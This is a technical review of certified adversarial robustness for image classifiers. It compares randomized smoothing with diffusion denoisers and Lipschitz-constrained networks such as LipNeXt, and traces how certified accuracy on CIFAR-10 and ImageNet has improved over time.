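An ordinary classifier tends to mislabel very noisy pictures because it wasn't trained on them. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base model, a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters, on noisy pictures. They certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5, compared with 16% for Lecuyer and colleagues. Part of this gain came from the better formula. Since no proof based on the vote share can improve on that formula, later gains at the same noise level and sample size had to come from the base model.

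Salman and colleagues kept the ResNet-50 and the certification procedure but changed the training. For each training picture, they searched for the small change that most damaged the network's average answer over noisy copies, then trained the network on noisy copies of the altered picture. This raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 56%. The best of several later training methods reached 57%.

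Denoised smoothing, which Hadi Salman and colleagues proposed in 2020, avoids retraining the classifier. A second network, the denoiser, removes noise from each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The two networks together count as the base model, so the proof still applies. With denoisers built for the purpose, the method certified only 33% of images at radius 0.5.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced the purpose-built denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures at many noise levels. They combined a public diffusion model with 552 million parameters and BEiT, a public classifier with 305 million parameters that labels 88.6% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. Without further training, the pair certified 71.1% of pictures at radius 0.5 and had a clean accuracy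 of 82.8%.

The only adjustment was to match the noisy copies to the diffusion model's training data, which were mixtures of the form √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise. Carlini and colleagues multiplied each noisy copy by √a, with a chosen so that (1 − a)/a = σ², and ran the denoiser once. Image generators normally run the denoiser hundreds of times, but here the repeated steps added details that were not in the original picture and caused the classifier to make mistakes.

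### Why accuracy jumped in 2022

Carlini and colleagues raised the figure from 57% to 71.1% without a better proof. They used the 2019 formula and wrote that their method "requires no new technical ideas". They used 10,000 copies per image, a tenth of the earlier number, which lowered the largest possible radius from 3.8σ to 3.2σ.

Several comparisons suggest that the base model is the cause. Kyungmin Lee tried a diffusion denoiser in 2021 and reached 41% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Carlini and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the weaker diffusion models available at the time. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, repeated the 2022 method with a classifier that was 81% accurate instead of 88.6%, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell to 61.0%.

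Training the diffusion model on a wide range of noise levels also helped, even though the task involves only one level. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues compared denoisers trained on different ranges of noise. For pictures with noise at σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier labelled 60.1% correctly after cleaning by a denoiser trained only at that level, and 72.3% after cleaning by one trained on the full range, as image generators usually are.

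Certification has benefited from scale mainly by reusing models trained for other purposes. Other researchers had already trained the denoiser and the classifier, so certification added only the compute needed to run them thousands of times. The combined base model had 857 million parameters, about 34 times as many as a ResNet-50. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 17.5 percentage points below BEiT's ordinary accuracy.

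But the benefit faded at large radii. At radius 3.0, Carlini and colleagues certified 13.1%, while the best specially trained classifier had reached 23.4%. They suspect that when pictures are very noisy, the denoiser fills in features of the wrong object. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) measured the distance between 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and their cleaned-up copies and found that it grew steadily with σ.

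### Results since the jump

Later in 2022, *DensePure* used the same denoiser and classifier but cleaned each noisy copy 40 times, with ten random denoising steps each time, and took the majority label as that copy's vote. This raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 77.8%, compared with 74.0% for the method of Carlini and colleagues in the same paper. Carlini and colleagues had reported 71.1% for their method, but they tested 1,000 images, so chance alone could account for this 2.9-point difference. The extra votes make certification slow. In tests by Lei and colleagues, a version with only five votes per copy took 52 minutes to certify one image.

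To reduce computation, Lei and colleagues trained a single network to give nearly the same internal representation to a picture at neighbouring noise levels, so that it removes noise and classifies in one run. With 10,000 noisy copies of each image, it took 6 seconds per certificate, compared with almost four minutes for the 2022 method with a classifier of the same size. It also certified slightly more images (62.6% against 61.0% at radius 0.5). A deeper version reached 64.0% with 100,000 copies. Accuracy was still rising with model size at the largest size they tested.

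Papers usually report results from the best noise level, σ, for each radius, so no single classifier achieves all the published figures. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) addresses this by choosing σ separately for each image. Because an attacker might alter the image to change that choice, the method also smooths the network that chooses σ. One vote certifies that the choice stays the same within some radius, and a second vote certifies the label. The certified radius is the smaller of the two radii, and the two error rates add up. Sun and colleagues also wrote the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

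The result is a compromise between noise levels. It certifies 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2.0. In the same tests, the 2022 method certified 64.4% and 0% at those radii with σ fixed at 0.5. With σ fixed at 1.0, it certified 47.8% and 24.0%. The paper's headline gains of 8.6% to 17.1% on ImageNet are relative improvements over another method that varies the noise.

The table compares these results. Clean accuracy is for the classifier used at radius 0.5, except for the single network, where it is the highest across three noise levels.

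| Method | Base model | Noisy copies per image | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise, 2019 | ResNet-50 | 100,000 | 67% | 49% | 37% | 29% |
| Training on attacked images, 2019 | ResNet-50 | 100,000 | 65% | 56% | 43% | 37% |
| Diffusion denoiser, 2022 | 552M denoiser, 305M classifier | 10,000 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% |
| Diffusion denoiser with 40 votes, 2022 | same two models | 400 denoising steps for each copy | 84.0% | 77.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% |
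| Single network, 2025 | vision transformer | 100,000 | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% |
| Noise chosen per image, 2025 | 2022 models, classifier retrained | 10,000 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% |

Neither of the 2025 methods in the table beat the best figures from 2022. The record may still have improved, because Hedayatnia and colleagues report a new best result on ImageNet. They search for the noise that causes the denoiser's most misleading mistakes and train the classifier on the resulting images.

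Progress may have been slow partly because researchers have kept using the same base models. Sun and colleagues started from the 2022 denoiser and classifier, and so did *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which improved on the earlier method at high noise levels. These papers test new ways of using the old models, so they don't show whether newer and larger ones would bring another jump.

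### The dimension barrier

All of these radii are ℓ2 distances, so they guarantee little against an attacker who changes every number in a picture slightly. If a picture has d numbers and each changes by e, the ℓ2 distance is e√d. For 150,528 numbers, √d is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 1/388, or about two-thirds of one brightness step (1/255).

Covering the common ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, σ would have to be at least 12.2 ÷ 3.8 = 3.2, more than three times the range from black to full brightness. The 2022 system's clean accuracy had already dropped to 60% at σ = 1.

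The factor of √d between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 radii is smaller for small images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so √d is about 55, and an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. At that radius, Salman and colleagues reached 68.2% certified accuracy in 2019, more than the 66.0% that the deterministic methods of bound propagation and branch and bound reached in 2026, although the smoothing certificates are only probabilistic. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, the deterministic methods did better, with 35.5% compared with about 25% for Salman and colleagues. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues reached 38.2% at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255.

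Cohen and colleagues hoped that other kinds of noise would suit other distances. Three papers from early 2020 showed that this can't work for ℓ∞ under fairly general assumptions. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) considered noise drawn independently from the same distribution for every number. For ℓp distances with p above 2, the largest certifiable radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). As p grows, ℓp approaches ℓ∞ and this becomes 1/√d. Gaussian noise already achieves these rates.

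In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) considered any noise distribution that protects every possible base model. The typical noise on 99% of the pixels must then grow at least in proportion to the ℓ∞ radius times √d, where d is the number of pixels. Because brightness has a fixed range, the noise obscures the content of large enough images.

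The third result, in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), is that no smoothing method that uses only the vote share can certify useful accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius that shrinks more slowly than 1/√d, or at an ℓ2 radius that grows with d. The proof is for two-way classification, and the paper leaves open whether an equally strong limit holds for more than two labels.

Higher resolution is less of a problem than these formulas might suggest. Cohen and colleagues point out that an image tolerates more noise at 224 by 224 pixels than at 56 by 56. Sixteen pixels in the larger version cover the same part of the image as one pixel in the smaller version, and averaging them cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ and the ℓ2 radius can be four times larger. But √d is also four times larger, so the ℓ∞ radius does not change.

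A similar caution applies to a 2021 bound that *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) presents as a limit on ℓ2 certificates. The bound puts the ℓ2 radius below 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a certain share of the noise. For Gaussian noise of fixed strength σ, the ball's radius grows roughly as σ√d. The bound is therefore about 5σ for any image size, so it doesn't imply that ℓ2 certificates get worse in high dimensions.

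The theorems also do not rule out every improvement, because they assume either a worst-case base model or a certifier that knows only the vote share. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* describes an existing method that measures many other properties of the base model and certifies larger radii, but runs 100 times slower. Double sampling takes a second vote with a different kind of noise to learn more about the model. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), a review, counted it as the only proposed solution with a proof. The review also covers methods that reduce the number of dimensions, on the theory that natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. The ImageNet results in the table use none of these methods and rely only on the vote share.

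## Networks built with a limited Lipschitz constant

Randomized smoothing needs thousands of runs because it assumes nothing about the model. The alternative is to build a network with a known limit on how fast its scores can change, so that a single run gives both a label and a deterministic certificate.

### From a margin to a radius

The limit on how fast the scores can change is the network's Lipschitz constant, L, with changes in both input and scores measured as ℓ2 distances. If an attacker moves the input by r, the scores move by at most L × r. The worst case is an even split, where the winning score falls by Lr/√2 and the runner-up rises by the same amount, so the margin shrinks by √2 × L × r. As in Murray's check, the certified radius is the margin divided by its fastest rate of change:

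margin ÷ (√2 × L).

Suppose L is 1, "cat" scores 1.2 and "dog" scores 0.7. The margin is 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5 ÷ 1.414, or about 0.35. Papers on these networks usually report certified accuracy at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42), so this picture would count as certified at the first two. With a budget of 36/255, an attacker could change one colour value by 36 brightness steps, or 100 values by 3.6 steps each.

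Multiplying every score by ten makes both the margin and L ten times larger, so the certified radius stays the same. Designers therefore usually fix L at 1 and train for large margins. One common loss subtracts √2 × ε from the correct label's score, so that label remains the highest only if its margin is large enough to certify a radius of ε.

A large margin is little evidence of robustness unless L is limited. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but changing the picture by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

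### Why layers should preserve distances

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant L of a whole network is NP-hard, so designers find an upper bound for each layer and multiply these bounds to bound L. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix, the layer's constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

The product of the layers' limits can be much higher than the network's true Lipschitz constant. If one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next does the opposite, the two together change nothing. Their true constant is 1, but the product of their limits is 2 × 2 = 4. For ten such pairs the product is about a million, so the certified radius is about a million times too small.

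Dividing each matrix by its largest stretch brings the product down to 1. But each pair then shrinks every distance to a quarter, so the radius for one pair is still four times too small. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) suggests that this kind of slack may be why its own layers have weaker certificates. After ten pairs, only about a millionth of the signal is left. Training gradients shrink in the same way, which is why *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) calls for orthogonal layers.

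An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the Lipschitz limit of 1 is exact for any number of layers. The activation functions between the matrices should preserve length too, but ReLU doesn't, because it replaces negative numbers with zero. Most of these networks instead use MinMax, which puts the larger number in each pair first.

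### Ways to make the weights orthogonal

An ordinary training step changes each weight freely, so an orthogonal weight matrix doesn't stay orthogonal. Most methods therefore train an unrestricted matrix and compute an orthogonal one from it on each forward pass during training.

Two of these methods start from a skew-symmetric matrix V, meaning that swapping its rows and columns flips the sign of every entry. In two dimensions, V depends on a single number t. The Cayley transform, (I + V)⁻¹(I − V), turns V into a rotation by 2 arctan(t). The matrix exponential, I + V + V²/2 + V³/6 and so on, turns it into a rotation by t radians. For t = 1, the angles are 90° and about 57°.

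Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply one small grid of weights at every position in the picture. In 2021 Asher Trockman and Zico Kolter used the Cayley transform to make convolutions orthogonal. Their method converts the picture into frequencies and inverts a matrix for each one, so the computation grows with the number of positions times the cube of the number of channels (the separate grids of numbers that a layer computes). The same year Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi published SOC, which approximates the exponential with its first few terms. Each SOC layer performs several convolutions instead of one, even after training, and the missing terms can leave its Lipschitz constant slightly above 1.

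Memory also limited how many layers a network could have. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, tried several kinds of layer in the same design. They could fit twelve SOC layers, six Cayley layers, or two layers of LOT, a 2022 method that finds a matrix square root by repeated approximation.

Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert avoided inversions and repeated approximation in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022). Their method, AOL, shrinks each column of the weight matrix according to its length and its overlap with the other columns. The result is exactly orthogonal if the columns are at right angles. AOL may shrink overlapping columns more than necessary, so training tends to push them apart.

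*A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Araujo, Havens and colleagues, 2023) showed that these methods satisfy the same condition. If a diagonal matrix T with positive entries satisfies xᵀWᵀWx ≤ xᵀTx for every vector x, the rescaled matrix WT^(−1/2) cannot increase any distance. Orthogonal layers have T = I, and AOL calculates T from the overlaps between the columns of W. Araujo and colleagues also used the condition to design SLL, a layer that subtracts a correction from its input instead of replacing the input, which helps preserve the signal in deep networks. They later found an error in their code and corrected their results. The correction probably explains why an older comparison gives SLL 51.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 108/255 and newer ones give 47.1%.

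LiResNet, which Kai Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves its convolutions unconstrained. Instead, training estimates each layer's largest stretch and penalises a high product of these estimates. This took little enough computation to use on the full ImageNet collection. However, the usual estimate approaches the true stretch from below, so Brau and colleagues warn that stopping the estimation too early makes L too low and the certified radii too large.

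Adding blocks to LiResNet stopped helping after about a dozen, even though the network still couldn't fit all of CIFAR-10's training images. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) added eight wide layers that connect every input to every output, which raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 70.0% to 73.4%. They then made these layers orthogonal with a Cholesky decomposition, a fast way to make a matrix's rows perpendicular. One pass through the training data took 32 seconds with this method, compared with 38 for the Cayley transform and 51 for the matrix exponential.

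Lai and colleagues' own network, BRONet, uses the matrix I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. This matrix reverses every direction that the columns of V span and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. V can be half as wide as the full matrix or narrower, so the matrix to invert, VᵀV, is smaller. But one layer can produce only these reflections, not every orthogonal matrix.

The choice of layer has mattered less than the number of methods suggests. In Lai and colleagues' comparison, seven kinds of layer certified between 76.4% and 78.3% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 36/255. On ImageNet, without generated images, BRONet certified 2.3 percentage points more than LiResNet. A new loss accounted for 1.3 of those points and the new layers for only 0.5. The loss gives less weight to images that already have large margins, so the network's limited capacity goes to the others.

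### LipNeXt

Kai Hu, Haoqi Hu and Matt Fredrikson designed LipNeXt (ICLR 2026) to reduce the computation orthogonal networks need, so that the networks can be made larger. They train the orthogonal matrices directly, so the network needs no conversion step when it runs. Each training step multiplies a matrix X by exp(A), where A is a small skew-symmetric matrix calculated from the gradient, instead of adding a correction to X. Since exp(A) is a rotation, the product stays in the set of orthogonal matrices, which mathematicians call a manifold.

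Calculating the exponential of A exactly would be slow, but large models are trained in small steps, so A is usually tiny. If its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, the program uses only I + A + A²/2. The first missing term, A³/6, then has a norm of at most about 0.00002. For larger norms below 1, the program adds one or two more terms, and from 1 upwards it calculates the full exponential. The extra work is normally at most five matrix multiplications per update.

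These small errors add up, so after each pass through the training data the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. It also steadies training by regularly moving the weights halfway back towards an earlier version. It does this by halving the accumulated rotation, because averaging the two matrices may not give an orthogonal one. The average of a quarter turn left and a quarter turn right, for example, is zero. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 falls from 73.2% to 72.3% without the orthogonal replacement, and to 72.4% without the moves back towards earlier weights.

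LipNeXt also has no convolutions. According to a theorem in *LipNeXt*, a convolution within one channel preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the picture and flip its sign. The published proof has a gap, and the theorem fails if the weights span the whole picture. On a ring of three positions, for example, the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 also preserve distances. The theorem does hold for the usual 3 by 3 grid of weights if the picture is at least five positions wide and high.

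The design therefore replaces convolutions with shifts. In each block, one sixteenth of the channels move one position up, and the same share move down, left and right, while the rest stay in place. Values that leave one edge return at the opposite one. An orthogonal matrix R mixes the channels before the shift, and its transpose reverses the mixing afterwards, so different blocks can shift different combinations. A second orthogonal matrix then mixes the channels again. With no shifts, certified accuracy at 36/255 drops to 53.6%, and if every channel moves it is 67.4%. The network may lose information about where things were in the picture, so the design also adds a learned number for each position, which raises certified accuracy by about one point.

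The activation function, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a share β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. It can't increase the distance between two inputs, since |a| and |b| are never further apart than a and b. With β = 0.5 and suitable rotations before and after, it is the same as MinMax, because the larger of two numbers is half of their sum plus half of their absolute difference. For 5 and 2, that gives 3.5 + 1.5 = 5. The best setting was β = 0.75, but the choice of β changed certified accuracy by less than a point.

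LipNeXt is therefore fast for its size. On eight H100 processors, a version with one billion parameters takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, while BRONet, with 86 million parameters, takes 10.5. LipNeXt also trains with 16-bit numbers, whereas BRONet's frequency calculations need complex numbers and LiResNet sometimes overflowed at 16 bits. However, the certificate assumes that every matrix is exactly orthogonal. Brau and colleagues point out that low-precision training makes the guarantee depend on the arithmetic used throughout the process. Murray exploited the same gap between a proof and the computer's arithmetic.

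### Why LipNeXt leaves out attention

Attention has no Lipschitz constant because it multiplies the input by itself. Doubling every embedding quadruples the scores, so the output can change faster and faster as the inputs grow. Researchers have tried basing the scores on the distance between tokens, but the resulting Lipschitz bound gets worse as the text gets longer. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

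Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, measured how much accuracy language models lose when their Lipschitz constant is limited. They modified attention so that its Lipschitz constant is bounded when its inputs are bounded, and trained models with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text. With L at most 10, the model was right 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴, which makes any certified radius practically zero. These bounds aren't directly comparable with those in the image papers, which measure distance differently. The true constant of the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound may be far smaller, since its activations never exceeded 160 on a large sample of text, but certifying a useful radius would require a proof of the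 smaller value.

### CIFAR-10 since 2021

The table shows results without generated training images. Each network has one clean accuracy and three certified accuracies.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley, 2021 | 21M | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC, 2021 | 27M | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| LOT, 2022 | 18M | 77.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% |
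| AOL, 2022 | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL, 2023 | 236M | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet with wide layers, 2023 | 83M | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose nearly 12 points in five years, but no later network in the table has passed AOL's 49.0% at 108/255. Part of the reason is that Prach and Lampert trained mainly for high robustness and accepted lower clean accuracy. A LipNeXt trained specifically for 108/255 might do better than 45.9%.

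The last two rows show a different problem, robust overfitting, which researchers first studied in adversarial training. A large network can keep its decision boundary far from each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in ways that don't carry over to new images. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. According to *LipNeXt*, even larger versions lost more certified accuracy.

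More training images reduce the problem, and diffusion models can generate any number of them. With generated images, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at the three radii. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) used generated data to raise the certified accuracy of LOT to 69.05% at 36/255, and that of SortNet, a network with a limited constant for ℓ∞ distance, to 41.78% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Bound propagation had reached only 35.5% at that ℓ∞ radius by 2026.

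Hu and colleagues varied the mix of real and generated training pictures. At 36/255, their network certified 69.2% when trained on real pictures alone, 75.4% on generated pictures alone, and 78.1% on three generated pictures for every real one. They think generated pictures help because they are easier, so a network with a small L uses less of its limited capacity on odd pictures near the boundary. That explanation applies to networks too limited to fit their training data. The largest LipNeXt models overfit theirs, so generated pictures may help for different reasons at different sizes.

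Although the supply of generated pictures is unlimited, the benefit of adding more is probably limited. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy. Those gains must flatten as accuracy nears its ceiling. Hu and colleagues released a set of 4 million generated pictures, 80 times as many as CIFAR-10's training set. That is more than six doublings, which at the same rate would add over 30 points. The actual gain was 8.9 points, so either generated pictures improve accuracy less than real ones or the gains had already begun to flatten.

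### ImageNet and the claim about scaling

*LipNeXt* concludes that "deterministic, Lipschitz-based certification can track modern scaling trends". Its main evidence comes from ImageNet, with separate networks trained for radius 36/255 and radius 1.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean, 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Clean, 1 | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
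| LiResNet with wide layers | 83M | yes | 49.0% | 38.3% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt holds the deterministic record at both radii, but its lead is much larger at radius 1. There it beats LiResNet by 8.2 points, although LiResNet is about 40 times smaller and nobody reported a BRONet result at that radius. At 36/255 it is only half a point ahead of a BRONet that has one twenty-third as many parameters and was trained with 2 million generated images. Adding data to a small network achieved almost as much as adding nearly two billion parameters. Combining the two might work even better, but LipNeXt's ImageNet results don't include training on generated images.

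The designers also varied width (the number of channels) and depth using 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The next table shows 32-block networks, each with roughly twice as many parameters as the one before.

| Width | Parameters | Clean | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64M | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | about 130M | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 256M | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 512M | 48.5% | 28.2% |
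| 4,096 | 1B | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each doubling in network size added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of slowing. This is the best support for the claim, because earlier Lipschitz networks stopped improving at much smaller sizes. But clean accuracy rose faster, so the gap between the two grew from 17.6 to 21.7 points.

Adding depth helped much less than adding width. At width 2,048, certified accuracy was 22.4% with 8 blocks, 24.7% with 16, 26.2% with 32, 26.9% with 64 and 26.8% with 128. Quadrupling the parameters by going from 32 to 128 blocks raised accuracy by 0.6 points, while quadrupling them by widening the network raised it by 3.8. With the total fixed at one billion parameters, 32 blocks did best, and both 8 and 128 were more than a point worse.

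The claim therefore holds in a limited sense. Wider networks improve steadily on ImageNet, at least up to two billion parameters, and can use the same low-precision hardware as other large models. But the gains are small for the computation involved. On all 1,000 classes, going from one to two billion parameters doubled the training time and added 0.9 points at radius 36/255 and 1.3 at radius 1. On CIFAR-10, larger networks improved at the largest radius only with extra data.

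Accuracy is also still low. The 2-billion-parameter network labels 57.0% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 88.6% for the much smaller BEiT, which learned from a larger image collection. At radius 1, the record of 22.4% is less than half the 54.3% that smoothing with a diffusion denoiser reached in 2022, although the certificates from smoothing are only probabilistic.

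## How fast certified accuracy rose in vision and how forecasts fared

Researchers have tested bound propagation, smoothing and Lipschitz networks on different datasets, distance measures and radii, so the accuracies of the three families aren't directly comparable. Their rates of improvement are easier to compare.

### Points gained per year

For each series, the table shows an early result, the record at the same radius, and the average gain in certified accuracy per year between them. Clean accuracy is in brackets.

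| Method and dataset | Radius | Early result | Record | Size | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 2018: 53.9% (68.3%) | 2026: 66.0% (83.5%) | 7 layers in 2026 | 1.5 |
| Bound propagation, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 2018: 32.0% (49.5%) | 2026: 35.5% (57.2%) | 7 layers in 2026 | 0.4 |
| Smoothing, ImageNet | ℓ2 0.5 | 2019: 49% (67%) | 2022: 77.8% (84.0%) | 25M → 857M | 9.6 |
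| Lipschitz, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 36/255 | 2021: 61.4% (74.6%) | 2026: 73.2% (85.0%) | 21M → 256M | 2.4 |
| The same, generated images added | ℓ2 36/255 | 2021: 61.4% (74.6%) | 2026: 81.7% (92.7%) | 21M → 512M | 4.1 |
| Lipschitz, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 108/255 | 2021: 32.1% (74.6%) | 2022: 49.0% (71.6%) | 21M → 136M | 16.9 |
| The same, generated images added | ℓ2 108/255 | 2021: 32.1% (74.6%) | 2026: 55.8% (92.7%) | 21M → 512M | 4.7 |
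| Lipschitz, ImageNet | ℓ2 36/255 | 2023: 35.0% (45.6%) | 2026: 41.2% (57.0%) | 51M → 2B | 2.1 |
| Lipschitz, ImageNet | ℓ2 1 | 2023: 14.2% (18.8%) | 2026: 22.4% (41.0%) | 51M → 2B | 2.7 |

The gains behind these averages were uneven over time. Bound propagation at 2/255 gained 3.3 points a year until 2020 and 0.9 a year since. At 8/255 it has gained only a tenth of a point since 2024. Smoothing on ImageNet improved most in 2022, and most methods from 2025 fell short of that year's record. No Lipschitz network trained without generated images has passed the 2022 result at 108/255.

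The Lipschitz series at 36/255 and both ImageNet series are still rising, but the networks have grown 12-fold on CIFAR-10 and about 40-fold on ImageNet. Generated images also raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, but most of that gain had come by 2023, when Hu and colleagues reached 78.1% at 36/255. The record has since risen by only 1.2 points a year.

Progress can also mean a larger radius at the same accuracy. In 2019, smoothing certified about half of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5. By 2022, it certified more than half at radius 1.5. These figures come from different classifiers, but the tripling in three years is the largest advance in any of the series.

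Linear interpolation between the published radii suggests that Lipschitz networks could certify half of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of about 63/255 in 2021 and 103/255 in 2022. With generated images, that radius had passed 108/255 by 2026. On ImageNet, no Lipschitz network certifies half the images even at 36/255. For bound propagation, the same rough calculation shows the radius rising from about 3/255 in 2018 to 5/255 in 2026.

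### Proofs against tests at 8/255

CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is the best benchmark for comparing certified and empirical robust accuracy, because researchers have worked on both for years. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A network that Yair Carmon and colleagues published in 2019 scores 59.53% on it. The record was 71.07% in 2023 and 73.71% in June 2024.

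In 2018 the best certified accuracy was 32.0%, while adversarial training gave 47% accuracy under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues, a gap of 15 points. By 2024 the gap had grown to 32 points, even counting the 41.8% certified accuracy that the Lipschitz network SortNet reached with generated images. Both kinds of accuracy have moved closer to the 99% clean accuracy of today's ordinary classifiers. Accuracy under attack went from 52 points below it to 25, and certified accuracy went from 67 points below it to 57.

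Much of the widening gap between empirical and certified accuracy probably comes from limits in the proof methods. The networks that do best under attack are large, and their training doesn't make them easier to verify. Some of the widening could also come from tests that overstate empirical accuracy, since a new attack may still lower it.

### What more computation can buy

Adversarial training accounts for most of the tested gains, and it is expensive. The usual recipe attacks each training image in ten steps before updating the network, which makes an update about nine times as costly as a normal one. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked whether more computation alone would solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million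 generated pictures, then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and the dataset:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving E. B and E also depend on how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones, so more realistic pictures lower E and speed up the approach to it.

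The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. Their best network, which set the 2024 record, used a little over 10²¹ operations. The estimate extends the fitted curve by a factor of up to a billion, so a small error in an exponent would change the answer greatly. The formula is more trustworthy near the sizes they trained, where it let them match the previous record with 20% less training computation and beat it by a percentage point with a network a third of the size.

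They also asked people to classify pictures that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. People agreed with the original label only about 90% of the time. One picture labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse to them. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, so a change of 8 steps per colour value can erase the few details that identify an animal. The study was small, and its match with the formula's 90% ceiling may be partly luck.

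The finding also affects certificates. If a permitted change makes a horse look like a dog, a certificate for "horse" guarantees the wrong answer on the altered picture, yet the benchmark counts it as a success. Certified accuracy of 100% at 8/255 would therefore indicate a badly chosen threat model.

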